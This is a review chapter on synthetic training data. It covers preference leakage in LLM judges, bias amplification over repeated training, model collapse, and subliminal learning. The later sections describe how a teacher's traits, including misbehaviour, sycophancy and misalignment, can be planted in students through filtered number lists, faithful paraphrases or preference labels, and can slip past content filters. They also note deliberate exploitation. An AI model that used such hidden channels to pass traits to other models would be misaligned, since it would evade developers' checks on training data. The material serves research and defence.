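Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team then trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning. The judges compared the resulting student models on two sets of test questions.

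For teachers A and B, the leakage score is

½ [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student against B's student, and M_A is the average of the win rates that judges A and B give A's student. The terms for B are defined the same way. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

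Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had an average leakage score of 23.6%. The score was 16.4% for students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students of the same pairs scored 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The large scores all come from pairs that include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may judge answers similarly, in which case adding a judge from a second company doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

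The team then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the teacher had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance: the teacher had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
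| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a first student model was trained on the judge's answers and then generated the training data for a second student. The leakage was almost as strong after this extra step, so a developer who checks only the second student's immediate teacher could miss it.

Leakage was much lower when the related model supplied only labels. In a DPO experiment, each judge chose between answers written by other models, and the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues present this as a difference between SFT and DPO, but the judge also had a smaller role in the DPO data, so most of the leakage could come from copying the teacher's text.

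A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without recognising its source. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had distinct styles. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cut it to 9.8%.

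The leakage score shows that judges disagree, but not which of them is right. A separate test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna, that was trained on text from GPT models. GPT-4 sometimes chose that model's answer when people preferred the other one, and sometimes made the opposite error. The rate of the first error was 17.8 percentage points higher. Some of this bias could come from features that GPT-4 favours in any model's answers, such as length.

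### Does leakage explain the advantage of synthetic data?

In the budget study, the evaluation judge came from OpenAI, the generator was a version of Llama and the labelling judge was a Qwen model. None of Li and colleagues' three relations obviously applies, but developers often train open models on text from other companies' models, so indirect inheritance is hard to rule out. The evaluation judge may also prefer model-written prose in general, which would favour models trained on Tulu 3 over models that had learned to write like Reddit users.

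The judges' instructions may also have introduced bias. For summarisation, the prompts for labelling the synthetic pairs and for the final evaluation began with almost the same question and used the same criteria of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The evaluation also heavily penalised long or badly formatted summaries, which may have hurt the models with longer answers.

Two of the paper's authors each judged the same 50 comparisons per task to check the evaluation judge. The team also compared the judge with a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, on a much larger sample.

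| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8 27B | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But each agreement rate is based on 50 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. The two people also co-wrote the study and followed the same instructions as the judge, so comparing their verdicts with the judge's can't reveal a bias in those instructions.

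Overall agreement also doesn't show which source benefits from the judge's errors. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of comparisons. If the errors fall equally on both sides, the win rate doesn't change, but if they all favour the trained model, they inflate it by 25 points. A difference in the judge's bias towards models trained on synthetic and human data could therefore account for Llama's 13-point gap on summarisation. To rule this out, the team would need to have people judge a larger sample from each kind of model and compare the judge's errors on the two.

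The early advantage of synthetic data on helpfulness is harder to dismiss. Training on a few hundred human pairs left the models close to their untrained level, while synthetic data raised Olmo's win rate to close to 90%. The models trained on synthetic data also gave much shorter answers, averaging 82 tokens compared with 288 after training on HelpSteer3, so a judge's usual preference for longer answers would have worked against them.

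### Judging expert work

Most people can judge whether a response is helpful or a Reddit post is well summarised. AI feedback is much less reliable when the judgement takes expertise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The test has 92 pairs, and the team estimated that other researchers would agree with its labels 77% of the time. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other frontier models scored within the range expected from guessing, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

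Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models precisely, but it does reveal specific errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

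Good human labels were also difficult to obtain. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and then kept only the judgements they were most confident in. Restricting the test to pairs with a large difference in score raised agreement further. In all, the researchers spent about 90 hours producing the 92 pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. At $150 an hour, each pair would cost more than a hundred times the price assumed in the budget study.

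In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer used such a model to label pairs of human and AI answers, a model trained on those labels would learn to reject the better answers.

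### When human labels are worth their price

The best argument for using synthetic labels in ordinary chat and summarisation is that human raters, not an LLM judge, found models trained on synthetic labels as good as models trained on human labels (Lee and colleagues). Synthetic labels are also cheaper, so a developer can cover many more prompts and select informative pairs. Human labels are an imperfect standard too, since annotators contradict themselves and some secretly consult chatbots.

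The case for human labels is strongest where the AI judge lacks knowledge or is biased, because repeated votes from the same judge can't correct either problem. HelpSteer3 also shows that carefully collected human data can keep improving some models after synthetic data stops helping.

Human labels may be even more valuable for checking a judge than for training a model. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 about its bias toward its student models, the bias didn't shrink, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference in error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 points. A developer could spend most of a labelling budget on synthetic pairs and the rest on a human sample large enough to measure the judge's errors for each type of answer. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether small amounts of targeted human data would also raise the performance limit of synthetic training.

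## Experiments on bias passed on through model-written text

In the preference leakage experiments, student models picked up their teachers' style. Model-written text can also carry social and political biases, such as making nearly every nurse in a set of biographies a woman. A reader can find these biases by examining enough of the text, unlike the hidden traits that some teachers pass on through unrelated data. Researchers have tested whether students absorb such biases, and whether the biases grow over several rounds of training on model-written text.

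### Biased biographies and survey answers

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write biased text, mixed it with human data and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Synthetic text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of each mixture, whose size was fixed at 3,600 biographies for gender bias and 2,833 survey questions for cultural bias.

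The prompts induced bias in six ways. They described one person or compared two, and in either case they stated one trait, stated several, or gave only a name that hinted at such traits. One prompt described two colleagues by gender and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". The gender experiments also used a neutral prompt that gave only the profession. In the culture experiments, the model answered survey questions as someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, or judged which of two people would agree more with a statement.

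The team then tested the students on ten tasks. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes after training on synthetic biographies, but more for men, so the pay gap widened. When the students chose whom to hire from eight names, they picked Spanish names more often than before and Arabic names less often. Their stories about characters with Arabic names contained more negative adjectives once the synthetic share reached 20%.

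The classification results are less clear. Students became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. This narrowed the gap, since accuracy was about 80–82% for men and 85–87% for women, although Li and colleagues describe the gap as wider. The students also became worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia. On less closely related tasks, such as detecting spam or hate speech, using 10–20% synthetic data generally helped. These changes were at most a few percentage points.

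A student's bias is hard to predict from its training text. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineers and professors. Yet the students trained on this text showed the largest disparities in hiring. The team also trained a model for five rounds on an equal mix of human-written text and synthetic text from the neutral prompt. The salaries it recommended rose for men and fell for women, by a few thousand dollars at most.

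The direction of the shift also depended on the model. In a larger experiment with 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, GPT-4o mini shifted toward women in both hiring and pay, although it already chose women far more often than men. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also shifted toward women, while four Qwen3 models shifted toward men. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier fairness training explains GPT-4o mini's result, but did not test this.

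Increasing the synthetic share also reduced the amount of human data, and no condition used balanced synthetic text. Some of the effects may therefore come from losing human examples rather than from bias in the synthetic text.

### Three attempted repairs

Li and colleagues tried three ways to stop a student from inheriting bias. The simplest put a warning before each synthetic example that it might contain bias. Another replaced names and cultural labels with a placeholder and gendered pronouns with neutral ones. The third added a penalty to the training loss:

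L = (average embedding of human examples − average embedding of synthetic examples)²

An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a text internally. The penalty pushes the model to represent the two kinds of text similarly on average.

All three repairs recovered some accuracy on women's biographies, and the warning did best overall. For salaries and hiring, the penalty worked best, mostly when the synthetic share was 20% or less. At 50%, some kinds of bias remained worse than with no synthetic text. Masking was generally the weakest repair for gender bias, probably because a biography can imply gender or status without the masked words. The penalty has a similar weakness, since two sets of biographies can have the same average embedding but link professions to gender differently.

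### One teacher or several

If a student model inherits its teacher's habits, mixing several teachers might dilute them. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They replaced the human answers in Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts, with text from either one Llama model or four models from different companies. They fine-tuned students on each version using LoRA.

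The table shows results for teachers of roughly the student's size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and here it was calculated by running the original Llama on its fine-tuned versions' answers. A higher figure means the student had moved further from what Llama would usually write. Self-preference measures how strongly the student preferred Llama's news summaries to others, with 0 meaning no preference.

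| Training answers | 8B: perplexity | 8B: self-preference | 70B: perplexity | 70B: self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 0.258 | 1.20 | 0.238 |
| One teacher | 1.26 | 0.193 | 1.15 | 0.179 |
| Four teachers | 1.38 | 0.159 | 1.26 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 | 2.41 | 0.060 |

The students' answers became even more predictable to the original Llama with one teacher, but less predictable with four. The students with four teachers also predicted unseen human answers better than the original models did. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that several teachers help preserve the range of a model's output. High perplexity alone is weak evidence for this, because a student that gave the same answer every time would also score high if the original Llama found that answer unlikely. But Schaffelder and Gatt also found that mixing teachers preserved variety in vocabulary,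 though it made less difference to variety in meaning.

The single teacher was always a Llama model, and in the table it was the model the student was fine-tuned from. The comparison is therefore also between a model's own text and text mostly from other models. Training on text from a single teacher made by another company would separate the effect of using one teacher from the effect of training on a model's own text.

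Using several teachers also did little to reduce a broader preference for machine-written text. The original 70B model favoured model-written summaries over human ones by 0.620, and training on four teachers of its size only reduced this to 0.608. For the 8B model, human data reduced both preferences to almost exactly zero. It chose each source's summaries about half the time, but a judge choosing at random would do the same, so it may not have become a fair judge.

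Using several teachers did not always make the students safer. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the students harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, and counted the answers that an LLM judge rated as harmful and well written. Of these answers from the four versions of the 8B model, 36% came from the version trained on one small teacher. For the 70B model, larger teachers made such answers less common when there was one teacher but more common when there were four. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models from different companies give the student conflicting examples of when to refuse. The judge was Llama 70B itself, and they did not check its ratings against human ones.

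### Why repeated training narrows a model

When models train on their predecessors' output for many rounds, rare kinds of text can disappear and quality can fall. Researchers call this model collapse. The simplest example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². Draw n samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from the new curve and repeat. The average squared distance of the samples from the true mean is σ². But the fit measures distance from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them, and this lowers the expected variance by σ²/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is

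σ² · (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 61% of the original variance remains on average after 50 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median is only about 37%. The mean also shifts, typically by about 0.6 of the original standard deviation, so each run ends with a narrower curve centred elsewhere.

Larger samples slow this loss but can't correct for a low sampling temperature. Developers often lower the temperature, which makes probable outputs even more probable. For a Gaussian, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9 in every round, so less than 1% of the original variance remains after 50 rounds, however many samples each round uses.

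Real data change the outcome because they pull every new fit back toward the original distribution. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round are fresh draws from the original Gaussian, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. Keeping all the earlier data also preserves most of the variance. In round k, only n of the pool's k × n samples are new, so the fit loses 1/(nk²) of its expected variance. These losses shrink so quickly that, with n = 100, more than 98% of the expected variance remains after any number of rounds.

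*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the equivalent result for language models. If each round uses only synthetic data, the model eventually produces only one outcome. The probability that a given outcome survives equals its original share. If 60% of a model's articles lean right, 60% of runs would end with only right-leaning articles and 40% with none. The average share across runs remains 60%, so random sampling alone can't explain a bias that grows in the same direction every time.

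A consistent rise in the share of right-leaning articles requires a systematic cause. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of right-leaning articles and 50% of the others, and each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in the filtered text. Even with more samples, the odds of a right-leaning article then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and a share of 50% becomes 86% after ten rounds.

### When real data preserve a bias

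An experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, shows why it matters which real data a developer keeps. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten further generations, each on articles the previous one had written. A classifier labelled 54% of the first fine-tuned model's articles as right-leaning, a share that peaked at 68% in generation 6. When the team included 10% of the real articles in every round, the share in generation 10 was 42%, and the text stayed coherent.

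A repeat of the experiment started with only centrist articles. As before, including real articles prevented the loss of quality, but the share of centrist output rose from 73% to 88%. The real articles were also one-sided, so they pulled each generation back toward the same bias.

The models generated text deterministically, so they could produce the same continuation every time even if it was only slightly more probable than the others. This may have caused part of the amplification. The classifier was also trained on coherent human-written articles, so its labels for the garbled text of later generations may be unreliable.

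### Loops that include user feedback

A deployed model's bias can also affect who uses it. People it serves badly may leave, and the next model trains on fewer of their prompts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* by reducing one group's share of the prompts on a fixed schedule. They measured preference bias, which is a model's tendency to produce the kind of content associated with the favoured group, and disparate bias, which is the difference in the model's accuracy between groups.

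In a news-writing task, right-leaning articles were the favoured group, and the other group's share of prompts fell from 40% to 22%. Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own articles for three rounds, and the right-leaning share of its output rose from 56% to 71%. A control model trained on human articles with the same changing proportions reached only 60%, so the synthetic text accounted for most of the rise. When training restarted from the base model in each round, the gap was much smaller, with 65% for synthetic text and 61% for human text.

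The simulated departure of users seems to have mattered less. In a similar test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share reached 74% when the disadvantaged group shrank and 75% when the group's share stayed constant. Keeping all the earlier data slowed the rise on the news task but didn't stop it. Adding a second teacher didn't stop it either. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote half of the training text for a small Qwen model, its right-leaning share still rose from 62% to 72%.

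Disparate bias, measured as the gap between accuracy on easy mathematics problems from Chinese school exams and accuracy on olympiad problems, fell over the rounds because overall accuracy declined. For example, if a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% on one group of problems and from 40% to 30% on another, the gap shrinks even though the model is worse at both. Developers who track only the gap would mistake this decline for progress.

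### A gender gap that grows with synthetic text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied repeated training on biographies. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, using continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict whole texts rather than answers to prompts. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then had it write new ones, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography or by following three examples. In some runs they kept updating the same model, and in others they restarted from an earlier version in each round.

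To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. The table shows the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points.

| Training text after the first round | Start | Highest | End |
|---|---|---|---|
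| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continued openings, same model updated | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Three examples, same model updated | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, model restarted | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Three examples, model restarted | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The human-only control makes this good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap. Existing associations became stronger in some professions. In one model that the team kept updating on continued openings, accuracy on nurses started 9 points higher for women than for men, and the difference grew to 43 points. In other professions, the gap varied erratically. For fashion models, it favoured women by 21 points in the fourth round and men by 24 in the fifth. A few swings like this can greatly change the average.

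Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model's general ability declines, so it could serve as an early warning. The first round supports this, since in the run with the largest gap, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Later rounds are harder to interpret. MMLU fell from 42% to 32% in that run, but it also fell to 35% with human text alone, so repeated training on biographies caused much of the decline.

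In the run where the gap returned to 13.5, the MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the smaller gap does not show that the model became fairer. Perplexity improved throughout, but the team measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text became more predictable.

### Differences from real training pipelines

These experiments used much smaller models than today's leading ones. The models in the repeated-training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and size can change the result. In Li and colleagues' tests, larger Qwen models generally had a wider pay gap. Some of the biases were also artificial. Li and colleagues wrote most of their prompts to elicit bias, and Wang, Cai and colleagues set in advance how quickly one group would disappear. The neutral biographies and the GPT-2 experiment show that bias can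 also grow without prompts written to elicit it, but they don't measure how strong it would be in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

Filtering is probably the largest difference between these experiments and what developers do. Most of the experiments used nearly all of the model's output for training, whereas developers often discard a large share of synthetic text, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that filtering could substantially change their results.

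Wang, Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that selection matters. In a small test, they replaced SFT with DPO and built preference pairs by scoring the fluency of the model's own articles. After three rounds with a shrinking group, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61%, and quality improved. They also tried generating at least four articles per prompt, favouring those that were fluent and similar to the original human article, and taking more from the disadvantaged group. This reduced bias more than any other method they tried on the news task. But it requires a human article for every prompt, and a developer with those articles could train on them directly.

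Filtering for quality alone may not remove bias, since a stereotyped biography can be fluent. If the filter favours one kind of content, repeated filtering will compound that preference, as in the example with a factor of 1.2. Developers would therefore need to compare the proportions of different kinds of content before and after filtering, as well as check the quality of what remains.

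## Experiments on traits passed on through unrelated data

Comparing a dataset's content before and after filtering reveals a bias only if the bias shows in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could pass from a teacher model to a student model through text that never mentioned it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

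### The number experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most follow-up studies use. The teacher gets a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation), such as "You love cats", and then continues short sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators. Researchers use SFT to train the student, which is the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining completions. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names the teacher's.

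According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to misbehave in many situations. A student trained on its number lists picked up some of this misbehaviour, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

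Two of their other results narrow down the cause. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's responses sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The order or context of the numbers must therefore have carried much of the signal. The trait also failed to pass between models that had started from different random weights.

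### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation explains why imitation can pull a student toward a teacher that began with the same weights. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + D, where D is small. Let f be the model's outputs on the number prompts, and J their Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

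f(θ₀ + D) ≈ f(θ₀) + JD

If the student minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

η Jᵀ(f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀)) ≈ η JᵀJD

The dot product of this step with D is η DᵀJᵀJD = η|JD|². This can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It is zero only if D has no effect on the outputs for these prompts. The cross-entropy loss used for language models adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J, but the dot product is still non-negative on average.

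If the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step, D is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any positive overlap with D strengthens it in the student too. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that are not trained to classify digits. A student that learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise learns to classify digits much better than chance, without seeing a digit or a label.

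The guarantee fails after many training steps because D is no longer the direction that raises the trait fastest. Suppose a model has two weights, with J = (1, 2) and D = (0.3, 0.1), and the trait is measured by the first weight minus the second. The teacher's trait has risen by 0.2. With η = 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.05, 0.1), which has a positive dot product with D but lowers the trait by 0.05. Li and colleagues also note that the exact result stops holding as the weights drift and as training examples interact.

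The argument also does not account for the student in the number experiment learning from sampled and filtered text rather than the teacher's full outputs. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so D is zero. In that case, the argument applies only if some small change in weights would imitate the prompt. The argument also does not establish how large the effect will be.

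If the teacher and student start from different weights, their Jacobians differ and the overlap can be positive or negative, so transfer is possible but not guaranteed. Human annotators share no weights with a model, and the PRISM experiment with neutral conversations found no clear transfer of national opinions.

### Paraphrases that keep the original meaning

Number lists make a clean test, but little of the text in fine-tuning datasets resembles them. Gisler and colleagues therefore used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, and asked it to paraphrase ordinary sentences faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They trained a control student on paraphrases by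 a teacher with no system prompt.

Paraphrases of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points over the control, and for eagles by 11.1. The gains for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant.

In another test, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by describing dolphins as vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and their preference for eagles by 12.8. Frequent mention of the animal can't explain this, because the control students were trained on paraphrases of the same insults and their preferences barely changed. A further fidelity check rejected only 1–2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the team found nine in which the teacher had softened or reversed an insult.

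This is strong evidence that a filter for meaning can miss the trait, but weaker evidence about how large the effect usually is. The statistical tests measured variation between questions, not between repeated training runs, and Nief and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the random seed used to generate the data. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

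### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. A LoRA update is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Qwen 2.5 7B named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training, and in 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced no subliminal learning for any of the animals tested.

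The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that named the wolf in 50% of its answers was trained and tested with the same default prompt. When tested without that prompt, it named the wolf in 13% of its answers. Switching off the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. A developer who tests a student with one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears with another.

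Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With LoRA, transfer occurred when they used Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not when they used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for every weight.

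Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning in Pythia-160M, a small base model, with full fine-tuning and plain SGD, so neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary in every model. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. This may explain some of the failures in other experiments, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with tuned SGD. The best learning rate for LoRA also varies with rank, and higher ranks may need more data, so researchers who keep the learning rate and the amount of data fixed across ranks can mistake poor training settings for a limit on transfer.

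These findings are compatible if LoRA and Adam make the effect easier to produce but don't cause it. The first-order argument doesn't depend on either. It predicts that training moves the student toward the teacher, but the shift may be too small to change an answer.

### What the student learns

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. To find the teacher's vector, they ran the model on the same number prompts with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations:

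v = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a number prompt and h is the model's activations just before it answers. The student's activations shifted further in the direction of v as training progressed, while those of students trained on neutral numbers aligned little with it.

The team then removed the vector v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they added v to a model with no trait prompt, the numbers it produced passed on the trait. In the trained student, undoing the shift along the student's own learned direction removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

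This account extends the first-order argument to a teacher that differs from the original model only in its prompt. Adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a constant weight there, so the vector can stand in for D. The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the animal's vector changed the original model's answers more strongly, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the answers, and the students acquired no preference for those animals.

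Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the account. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that students imitated a steering vector if the researchers had added one to the teacher, but not if the teacher had a system prompt. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe took their reference vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the change that the trait prompt made on number prompts. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers and failed, which the difference in vectors can't explain.

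Their other main experiment tests why the numbers carry the trait. The animal might have a meaningful association with certain numbers, such as cats with nine, or one model's weights might link them by accident. The researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same altered model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should weaken meaningful associations and create more accidental links, so this result favours the accidental explanation.

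*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence from other work that the signal lies mostly in a few "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. It reports that masking these tokens during training mostly removes the transfer. This fits the steering-vector account, since a vector could change the model's choice of token at only a few positions.

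In their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain how such weak signals add up. Suppose the trait prompt raises the log probability of each of the teacher's lists by an average of 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 lists, the total signal is 0.5 and the random variation is about 1. Over 10,000 lists, the signal is 50 and the variation is about 10. Fine-tuning on all of them can therefore move the model toward behaving as if it had the prompt, even though no single list reveals the trait.

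### Transfer between different models

The lecture notes assume that different models represent text in roughly similar ways, so traits could pass between them. Blank and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to one model. Tang and colleagues tested this by training students on numbers from teachers with different starting weights, data order, pretraining text, size or architecture. They counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

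| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
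| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row of the table, so it does not require a shared starting point, although sharing one makes it much stronger. The gains shown overstate the typical effect between different models because the table leaves out runs that did not beat every control. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

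Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lay in the frequencies of the numbers. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists. After this change, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. The Pythia result differs from the shuffling result for GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

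The team repeated the experiment with versions of each model saved during pretraining. Transfer was weak in early versions and rose sharply in later ones. Some versions were better teachers than students, while others were better students. Finding no transfer between one pair of models therefore doesn't show that either is safe to use with a different model.

### Preference labels and judges' scores

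A judge model can pass on a trait even if it writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt, with no trait in its instructions. A second copy of the model served as the judge. For each list, they calculated how much prompting the judge to love a particular animal increased the probability it assigned to that list. They labelled the list with the largest increase as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest as the rejected answer.

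Training the student on these pairs with DPO raised its preference for the judge's favourite animal, and reversing the labels lowered it. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The student wrote both lists in each pair, so the only information it received from the judge was which list the judge favoured.

By comparing the judge with and without its trait prompt, the team removed almost everything else that affected its choices. An ordinary LLM judge would probably send a much weaker signal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept the judge's full score. Its students, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained with GRPO on the probability that the judge assigned to each list. The trait accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judge's total effect.

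The team compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. They detected transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate in 17 of 48 set-ups. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the students' sampled answers hardly changed. Removing the difference between the two judges' scores removed the transfer, which is good evidence that this difference caused it. The team detected no transfer with judges from another model family. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected what some students wrote, so the risk isn't limited to harmless preferences.

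Ordinary preference data can carry similar signals. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected pairs from an existing dataset by how well they agreed with a trait prompt. Training on the selected pairs made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one used for selection. A dataset builder who uses a model to select pairs might produce a weaker version of this effect by accident, and someone could exploit hidden signals deliberately.

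### What dataset builders can check

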